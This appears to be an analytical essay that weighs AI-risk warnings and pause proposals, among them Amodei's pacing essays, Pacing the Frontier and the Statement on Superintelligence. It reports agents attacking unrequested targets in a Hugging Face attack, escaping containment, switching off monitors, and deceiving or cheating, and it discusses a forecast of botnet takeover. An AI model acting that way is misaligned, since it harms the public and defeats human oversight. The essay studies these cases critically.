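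Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon did not answer the most essential question, which is what anyone should do. Coxon had mentioned a temporary ban, but a reader who wanted to support one would still need to know whom it would bind and what would end it.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) says OpenAI told the newspaper that an investigation had found violations of its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that on 9 October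 the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not specify what each researcher had done.

The three replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies that they also made public. They gave a different explanation for each case:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation at the time, and he had tried to follow them as they stood.
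- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still detect misbehaviour, for instance by reading a model's written reasoning. Board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT staff to remove her access, but they failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

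They denied leaking to the press. They wrote that contact with independent safety organisations had been a normal and encouraged part of their work, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outsiders, and to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access.

Both accounts could be largely true. An employee can follow his team's habits and still break a written rule, especially while managers are rewriting it. Wang's account would also explain why OpenAI mentioned "accessing" information in its statement. Settling the matter would require comparing the messages and access records with the policies in force at the time. METR presumably has its side of the correspondence with Korbak, but may not be free to publish it. OpenAI could let an outside lawyer read everything and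 announce a finding without revealing much about its models.

Whoever is right, employees who can't tell what the three did wrong may avoid conversations that the company would have allowed, including the ones an embedded evaluator needs to have. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing the rule, even if it never discusses the three cases.

The letter also calls for companies that rely on monitoring for safety to halt work that makes models harder to monitor. It gives no measurements showing that monitoring is getting worse, but it quotes a public remark by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the ability to monitor models' reasoning is "trending in a negative direction". Readers can therefore confirm that he shares the worry, but not how large the decline is.

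### What a warning without documents is worth

Insiders know more than the public about what happened at work and what their colleagues say in private. They have much less of an advantage in predicting whether superintelligence would kill everyone, because nobody has built it. If the engineer wrote that she had seen a model switch off its monitor, her claim would be narrower than Coxon's, but readers would have more reason to believe her, because she was there and the company could produce the logs if she were wrong.

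Giving up money or a career is good evidence that someone is sincere, but people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, so it is poor evidence that they are correct. Hubinger and Marks took a different risk by agreeing with a critic of their employer while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Few companies would choose to advertise that they have no adequate plan for controlling their product, which weakens some sceptics' claim that talk of extinction is a way to advertise how powerful the product is.

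People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff. If a company has 3,000 employees and only one in a hundred expects a catastrophe, 30 people could each publish a sincere and frightening letter. There is also a bias in the other direction, because some of the most worried researchers never join an AI company, and employees who stay often own shares in theirs. An independent, anonymous survey would show how common the worry is and whether Marks is right that it increases with seniority.

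The size of a warning's audience is not evidence for its claims. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, whereas Jan Leike's similar warning on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had about 6 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, since the public had turned against data centres in the meantime. He also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen whether the claim is true or false.

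Warnings are hardest to assess when the people giving them may not be free to disclose the decisive point. When Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, he wrote that "the world is in peril" but did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Readers could not tell whether he had seen something he could not disclose or was worried for reasons that were already public.

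The engineer can avoid some of this ambiguity without publishing the logs. After taking legal advice, she could say whether her concern comes from a particular event or from general arguments, whether she has reported it, and to whom. She could also suggest a question for someone with more power to ask. Even an anonymous remark can prompt such a question. An OpenAI employee told Time that incidents related to the Hugging Face attack had "been happening for a while" inside the company. On 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted the remark in a letter asking OpenAI to list every case in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. The remark was a good reason to ask for the list, though it would be a very weak reason to halt AI development.

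## Judging the calls to pause or slow AI from 2023 to 2026

Senator Blumenthal could act on a single anonymous remark because he was asking OpenAI only for a list. The best-known public calls about the pace of AI involve much larger requests. Five questions help compare them: who should do what, what reasons the proponents give, which of those reasons an outsider can check, whether the proponents argue that slowing down would help, and what would end the slowdown.

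The table applies these questions to six texts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, organised the open letter of March 2023 and the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Dario Amodei published his two essays on 12 September and 30 November. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which attacks Amodei's company, Anthropic.

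| Call | Who should do what | Main reasons | What outsiders can check | Does it argue that slowing would help? | What would end the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Laboratories stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, or governments make them | Threats to information, jobs and human control, and an uncontrolled race | The cited papers, many of them about narrower harms | Briefly: time to write shared safety rules | Six months or more, with no test for resuming |
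| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Unnamed authorities prohibit superintelligence | A list of dangers, up to extinction | Very little in the text itself | No | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government supports work on tools for slowing down | AI research may soon be automated, and nobody can slow down alone | Partly, through company figures and METR's later work | Briefly: time for security and oversight | Not applicable, since it asks for no slowdown yet |
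| Amodei, September 2026 | Companies admit evaluators and agree on limits, with government help | Faster progress, the Hugging Face attack and a forecast of worse | The attack well, the acceleration partly, the forecast hardly | Yes: a year or two would help greatly | Safety work keeping up with capabilities |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Congress passes five kinds of rule | The same, with AI overtaking people in more fields | Anthropic's own first steps, with evaluators' help | Yes, building on September | A fixed wait for each model, and thresholds tied to safety |
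| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, November 2026 | Everyone rejects Anthropic's bid for power | Anthropic races, has weakened its pledges and lobbies for itself | The policy changes and much of the lobbying | No | Not applicable |

### The six-month letter

The 2023 letter appeared two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They argued that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks and laboratories were racing to build systems nobody could understand or reliably control. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety rules. Much of the remaining case consisted of rhetorical questions, such as whether we should automate away all the jobs. Most readers would say no, but they could say so without knowing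 how likely a model slightly better than GPT-4 was to do it.

Some of the researchers cited in the letter objected to it. Its first citation was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two of their co-authors replied within days. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but thought that talk of powerful digital minds hyped the technology and drew attention away from what companies were already doing to workers and the public. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the letter also cited, told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to make serious risks worse. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing someone for a sentence does not mean that they endorse the letter.

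Tegmark was right about how citation works, but readers tend to assume that research cited for a demand supports it, and a 2021 paper could hardly explain why the limit should be set at GPT-4. A pause can also be a good idea for reasons its supporters don't give, as the title of Ienca (2023), *Don't pause giant AI for the wrong reasons*, suggests. The reasons still matter because they determine how people use the pause. Someone worried about exploited workers would spend the six months on transparency rules, while someone worried about losing control of AI would spend them on alignment research.

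A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence supported slowing AI down but doubted that a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would help. Hardly any company except OpenAI could have trained such a model in that time anyway, so the demand applied to almost nobody else. Rivals could have used the time to catch up, and OpenAI might then have planned an even larger training run to regain its lead. The post favored requiring outside tests of each new generation of models before anyone trained the next.

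A reader of the post passed on another objection, from the researcher Matthew Barnett. If chips and algorithms keep improving while a ban stops large training runs, developers will have more computing power to use when the ban ends, and AI may jump ahead. Barnett called this a hardware overhang. The size of the jump depends on how long the ban lasts. If usable computing power quadruples every year, developers could immediately scale up twofold after a six-month ban and about a millionfold after a ten-year ban. The objection is therefore weak against the 2023 letter and much stronger against a long ban that might end suddenly, for example in a war.

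No laboratory stopped because of the letter. Altman said it lacked technical nuance about where to pause, though he added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter appeared.

### A ban until scientists and the public agree

The Statement on Superintelligence is one sentence with a short preamble. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signers include Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

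These conditions improve on the 2023 letter, which gave no test for resuming. The second is unusual because it makes acceptance by the people at risk part of the demand. That brings the statement close to public justification, although winning strong support from a majority is a much lower bar than making a law that every reasonable person could accept.

The text does not specify who decides when a consensus exists. Specialists who studied the same six premises of Carlsmith's argument gave estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%, so agreement may be decades away or impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares think that tests on weaker systems cannot show whether a method will work on a superintelligent one. If they are right, the evidence for a consensus would exist only after somebody had broken the ban. A signer who expects this is asking for a permanent prohibition and should say so.

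The preamble to the 2025 statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Sanders–Casar bill sets a lower threshold, matching human performance across a broad range of tasks, and its ban has no end. Signing the statement is therefore not an endorsement of the bill.

### Asking for the tools to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* argued in a few sentences that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that AI might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control, and that society may need more time. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. It therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

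This conclusion is easier to defend than a call for a pause, because someone can want the option of slowing down without expecting to use it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed although he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

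Other signers want much more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought people might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee who signed said he was not in favour of stopping. All of them could sign because the text is neutral between their positions.

Nate Soares criticised the text clause by clause in a commentary reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The opening sentence describes a better future that is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts were arguing over whether the chance of destroying civilisation was 2–20% or above 90%, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed that way about its safety. He also thought "emerging risks" let the public imagine today's misbehaving agents while signers had human extinction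 in mind. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was the right choice, because a plainer text would have lost signers. The ambiguity may have been good politics, but it also means that nobody can tell from the list how many signers hold the more alarming view.

The statement does not specify the tools. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes pacing to mean moderating when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. Pacing in this sense would require someone to define the level, measure whether a model had reached it, and detect anyone secretly training a model above it. The project suggests the United States might start with domestic rules before seeking an international agreement.

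### Amodei's four premises

Amodei signed the July statement and went further in September. Amodei argued that companies must slow the growth of capabilities now, and his case depends on four premises:

1. Since roughly the summer of 2026, AI has advanced drastically faster, mainly because AI is helping to build AI.
2. In the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.
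3. Within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels, if researchers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

In September, readers had little public evidence for the first premise beyond the figures Anthropic released in June. METR's assessment, seven weeks later, supports the premise for Anthropic and, less strongly, for the industry overall. But METR compared the whole year since October 2025 with the period before, so its main result does not show that the pace jumped in the summer.

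The second premise has the best public support because of METR's investigation. When Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group, he was interpreting their motives, which are harder to establish than their actions. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This matters because the attack alone might be a reason to slow down only OpenAI.

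Amodei's forecast is much harder to check. It covers about March to September 2027 and combines four claims: agents will be able to seize and hold enormous numbers of computers, they will still be misaligned, they will escape from their developer, and defenders will fail to remove them. The attack is evidence that agents may try something like this, but weak evidence that they would succeed, since Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, as Nolan reports. Amodei also presented the forecast as a worry about what could happen, so the absence of such a takeover in 2027 would not refute it. A developer could make it testable by releasing agents into an isolated copy of a large network, with human defenders, and publishing how many machines the agents still held after a week.

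The fourth premise matters most for the decision because it supplies *r*, the share of the danger that a slowdown would remove. Amodei compared studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act as agents, deceive and cheat, so he thinks researchers finally have something to learn from. But Planned Obsolescence had described the release of GPT-4 as the start of a golden age for alignment work, since models were finally powerful enough for useful experiments. These views of 2023 cannot both be right, and researchers could help settle the matter by checking how many of the methods developed on that generation of models still work on current ones. If few do, Amodei was right to think a pause in 2023 would have been premature, but the same result would raise the possibility that work on today's models will be obsolete by 2028.

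Amodei has never supported a halt. In November, he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, it will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The first two reasons also count against pacing, though less strongly, so his preference for pacing over a pause rests largely on the third. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts this third claim without arguing for it. Amodei could answer the complaint by naming a test result that would make him stop.

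### From an essay to a fourteen-day wait

The November essay makes five proposals for legislation on pacing, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Frontier companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a model or use it internally. The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their release and internal training. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. They also could not train or deploy models above certain thresholds without matching gains in safety.

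Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. This pause protects the public from misuse, but it does not by itself stop Anthropic from using the models to build better ones.

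The mathematician Olle Häggström thought Amodei's plan would barely slow the AI race. In September, he had compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and the plan to slowing to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85. He calculated that if six more generations of models separate us from a system nobody can stop, a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days in total.

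A similar calculation gives the effect on speed. Suppose that a company produces a much better model every six months and makes no progress during the wait. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by about 33% to 49%. These are upper limits, because staff could keep working with the previous model during the wait. Offsetting a doubling of speed would require another six months per model. The six-week delay is more substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it applies to one model.

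Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever rivals do. The writer Scott Alexander argued against this policy, known as SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin replied in its favour. If rivals would quickly replace Anthropic's work, stopping alone would remove little of the danger directly. Supporters therefore have to show that Anthropic's example would influence governments or other companies, and nobody has measured how likely that is.

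### Endorsements and objections

Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed the September essay within hours, according to Parekh. Their support committed them to little, because Amodei had not yet given a figure for how much anyone should slow down. *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"* (정, 2026), a Korean report, describes Altman, Hassabis and Musk as sympathetic to Amodei's safety concerns. Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Musk's record since signing the 2023 letter is a reason to wait for action before counting any of these endorsements as a slowdown.

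Jensen Huang followed Amodei on stage at a conference in San Francisco three days after the essay appeared. He called safety a top priority, but said it is an engineering problem and companies don't have to slow down to achieve it. He said they can test thoroughly and not release a product they cannot show to be safe. This is a reasonable answer to the dangers of released products, but it does not address the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing.

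Huang later became more dismissive. He had advised laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control, but a few weeks later he said there was no risk of AI ending the world by 2030 (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He called existential fears a "distraction" that was "not grounded on science" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no method can support an estimate of extinction risk, an estimate of zero is no more scientific than one of 10%. Nvidia would also lose chip sales in a slowdown.

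David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down on their own if they were so worried. In remarks quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), he accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could "form a cartel". He also said the market already punishes unpredictable models, so trading some power for reliability was simply good business after the Hugging Face attack.

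The cartel objection deserves an answer, because companies that agree to hold back their products may also keep prices high and newcomers out. Amodei accepted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Limits set by a government would protect the public better than limits the companies set in private. Sacks's faith in the market is less convincing. METR found that Anthropic was speeding up, but this is only weak evidence against him, because much of the year that METR measured came before the attack. Sacks also complained that companies wanted a system of approval to replace product liability. Amodei answered that complaint in November, when he wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability.

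The *Free Beacon* added that cooperating with China on the pace of AI development would give away the American lead. To limit that loss, Amodei's plan would keep export controls on chips and require ways to verify that China complies. It is still unclear whether anyone can verify compliance.

President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, two days after the essay, but his administration treated the subject more seriously. That month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and it later drew up the Accord, which commits companies to working with outside evaluators.

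Other critics suspected a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to his business ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argued that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would force rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. When Anthropic announced its November steps, its shares rose about 8% in early trading. This suggests that investors did not see the steps as a great sacrifice, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

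A person's motives matter more when readers have to take more of the argument on trust. People outside Anthropic have examined the acceleration and the Hugging Face attack, so Amodei's interests hardly matter for those premises. Readers depend mainly on his judgement for the botnet forecast, the value of an extra year and the belief that companies can build AI safely, and they have good reason to discount it somewhat. They also depend mainly on Huang's judgement for his figure of zero, and have similar reason to discount it somewhat.

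### The statement against Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement* attacked those motives a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It said that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and that the company uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

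*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists three more specific charges made by the organisers: that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Readers can partly check all three against what Anthropic told investors, the old and new versions of its policy, and the draft bill that Politico published.

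Someone could confirm every charge and still be unsure about the conclusion, because the statement gives no standard for a safe AI company. If the phrase means a company whose models cannot cause a catastrophe, no frontier developer qualifies. If it means one safer than its rivals, the signers would have to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, Google and the others, which they do not do. The signers also call on people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, but do not explain what that would involve for an investor, an employee or a senator.

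Soares, who signed, gave a fuller argument the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his username, So8res (2026). Leaders of AI companies admit a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, and excuse themselves by saying they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. Soares did not claim to know whether that can ever be moral, but he argued that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei could reply that his essays are an attempt to do so. They would then disagree about whether Anthropic is doing enough, which people can judge from its lobbying and spending.

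The statement does not call for slowing AI down, although several of its signers want that, including Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed it. Their agreement is evidence about Anthropic's reputation, not about how fast anyone should build AI.

### What signatures can show

Short statements are good at showing people that others share their view. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and hundreds of researchers signed a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people had found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Researchers who worry in private may keep quiet because they think they are alone, and their silence leads colleagues to think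 the same. A public list of signatures shows them that others are worried too, and that everyone can see this. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. But the 2023 sentence did not call for any specific action, so company heads could sign it and keep developing AI at full speed without contradicting themselves.

The size of a list can mislead readers about how widespread a view is. A copy of the list for *Pacing the Frontier* from 28 July, the day of its release, has 1,134 signers, of whom 867 gave their names and 267, or 24%, were anonymous. The statement's own site later gave 1,171, and Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day after the release. He also reproduced estimates by the researcher Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the first evening with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

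| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

About 4% of the staff at these three companies had signed. The other 96% may have disagreed, had doubts about the wording or not yet seen it, so the list is weak evidence of what a typical employee thinks. Senior people were much more likely to sign, and the signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Readers cannot check who the anonymous signers are. The number of anonymous signers may mean that some employees thought it risky to support even a mild statement, although both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

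Agreement among experts is some evidence that they are right, but usually less than the number of names suggests. Suppose that *n* people each estimate the same quantity, and that their errors have a correlation of *ρ* because they read the same essays and work in the same offices. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent people. With 1,134 signers and a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to about ten. Adding another thousand employees of the same companies would barely change it, while a few well-informed people from outside could add a lot.

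Expertise also has to match the claim. Employees of frontier companies are well placed to say how close those companies are to automating their own research, but they have no special knowledge of whether governments can enforce a treaty. The Fields Medalists who signed the statement against Anthropic are among the world's best judges of proofs, but that gives them no particular insight into a company's safety policy.

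Organisers could make signatures more informative by asking each signer which premise convinced them and how likely they think the danger is. *Pacing the Frontier* goes a small way towards this by letting signers add comments. When the site showed 1,171 signers, 76 had commented. A doubter can learn more from those comments than from the other names, because some of the comments give reasons she can dispute.

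## Deciding whether to act on an unpublished argument

Readers of an open letter can argue with the reasons its signers give, but sometimes people have to decide whether to act on an argument they haven't seen. Suppose a foundation is about to pay a university group to train a large AI model, and a respected safety researcher urges the foundation's grants officer to cancel. She tells him that she has a decisive argument that the training method is dangerous, but that showing it to anyone would teach them the method. The officer has to decide how far to believe her and what to do in the meantime. An official who hears this about a company's model, or a scientist who hears it about his own project, has the same problem.

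### How far to believe a claim nobody can check

The officer can treat the researcher's statement as evidence. Its strength depends on how much more likely someone like her is to say this when she is right than when she is wrong.

The following numbers are illustrative. Before she calls, the officer gives a 10% chance that a sound argument against the project exists. If it does, he thinks she would tell him so with probability 0.5, since she might have missed it or kept quiet. If it doesn't, he thinks she would still make the claim with probability 0.1, perhaps through an honest mistake. Suppose also that she later publishes the argument, and that 90% of sound arguments survive public criticism but only 20% of unsound ones do. The effect is easiest to see in 1,000 similar cases:

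| Stage | Sound argument | No sound argument | Chance it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she speaks | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| She says she has one | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| She publishes it and it survives | 45 | 18 | 71% |

Her word alone should raise his belief from 10% to about 36%. If the argument then survives criticism, his belief should rise to about 71%. If critics refute it, his belief should fall to about 6%, lower than before she called.

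The researcher's word is weaker evidence if she has a motive to exaggerate. If her own group would get the money instead, the officer might think there is a 40% chance she would make the claim even without a sound argument. Her word then raises his belief only from 10% to 12%. Even if she then publishes the argument and it survives criticism, his belief should reach only about 38%, compared with 71% if she had nothing to gain.

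Several speakers can be much more convincing than one, but only if they reached their views separately. If three researchers made the claim independently, with the same probabilities as in the table, the officer's belief should rise to 93%, but if two of them are repeating what the third told them, it should stay at 36%. He should therefore ask each researcher whether she has read the argument herself and who told her about it.

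He can also offer to let someone they both trust read the argument in confidence. Suppose a person with a sound argument would refuse this offer 20% of the time and a person without one would refuse 60%. A refusal should lower his estimate of the probability that the argument is sound from 36% to 16%.

The 0.1 is the most doubtful number here. People rarely find out whether a secret argument was sound, so hardly anyone has a track record on such claims. The officer can look at how the researcher's public predictions turned out, but the researcher may be more careful when she knows that others will check.

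### Allowing for mistakes in a safety argument

Conversely, a company may claim to have a confidential argument that its model is safe. Even an excellent argument can contain an unnoticed error. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to allow for this, using the safety reviews of the Large Hadron Collider as a test case.

Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning is right, *P*(*X* | *A*). The chance that a decision maker needs is

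*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering the report's estimate would barely change that total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the white dwarf argument, spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. A mistake in a long calculation is far more likely than that.

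A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. They suggest asking separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built from it fits the case, and whether the calculations are right. For a company's safety argument, the theory might be that an AI can be trusted if it behaves well when it thinks nobody is watching. The model might be that the company's tests make the AI think nobody is watching, and the calculation might be the software that scores the tests. If a reader is 99% sure of each, the chance of at least one flaw is about 3%.

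A second argument helps a great deal if it does not share the first one's assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The overall risk in the example would fall to about two in a billion. But outsiders can't tell whether two confidential arguments are independent, and secrecy also excludes most of the people who might find a flaw. LA-602, the bomb project's secret report on igniting the atmosphere, therefore deserved less confidence in 1946 than it would have after physicists everywhere had read it.

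The correction also lowers very high estimates. Suppose the researcher tells the grants officer that her secret argument makes a disaster 99% likely. He thinks there is a 36% chance that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 5% without it. His estimate should be 0.99 × 0.36 + 0.05 × 0.64, or about 39%. That is still alarming, but it leaves more room for a cautious response short of cancelling everything.

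### When anyone can act alone

The researcher's silence has a separate justification. Other people may have found the same dangerous method, and if any of them publishes it, the restraint of the rest achieves nothing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several well-meaning people can each act alone, and each relies on her own judgement, someone acts more often than would be best.

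Suppose ten people know the method, publishing it would be a mistake, and each has a 5% chance of deciding to publish. If they decide independently, there is a 60% chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) that all ten hold back and a 40% chance that at least one publishes. With fifty people, the chance that at least one publishes is 92%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the person who publishes is probably the one who most underestimates the harm.

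Building a dangerous system has the same structure. If ten laboratories could each build it, the least worried of them decides for everyone. A halt that needs everyone's agreement is different, because a mistaken halt happens only if all ten laboratories wrongly agree to it. If each has a 5% chance of making that mistake, the chance that all ten make it cannot exceed 5%, however much they influence one another. Such agreements tend to fail by blocking a halt that would be wise. If each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting one, the chance that at least one refuses is again 40%.

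A mistaken halt is more likely when any one of several officials can impose it. If three government departments could each order a model off the market, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one mistaken order would be about 14%. A mistaken order would be less harmful than publishing a dangerous method, though, because the department could withdraw it, which is impossible with a published idea.

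Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act on their own judgement. For example, they might talk to one another first or follow the majority. Even a mild version works well. If the ten people in the example agreed not to publish unless at least two of them favoured it, the chance of publication would fall from 40% to about 9%.

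*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the curse. Someone who notices that nine capable colleagues have stayed silent can take this as a reason to doubt her own view. This works only if she knows they exist, which secrecy often prevents. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends acting without general consent. It is a fair warning against using the curse to silence every dissenter. An employee who reveals that her company has hidden an accident also acts alone, and her colleagues may have kept quiet out of fear rather than good judgement.

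### OpenAI's board in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The directors told the public that he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive four days after his dismissal.

Because the directors gave so few reasons, some people guessed that the board had learned of a dangerous breakthrough. The law firm WilmerHale later interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. Gerut (2024), in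 *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, reports that the lawyers also found that the directors had not realised the dismissal would destabilise the company and had not given Altman a chance to respond.

OpenAI's board may have had good reasons for dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, gave some in an interview the following May, including that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. By then it was too late to affect the outcome. The employees had worked with Altman for years, and the directors were asking them to trust a conclusion that contradicted much of what they had seen, without giving them evidence for it.

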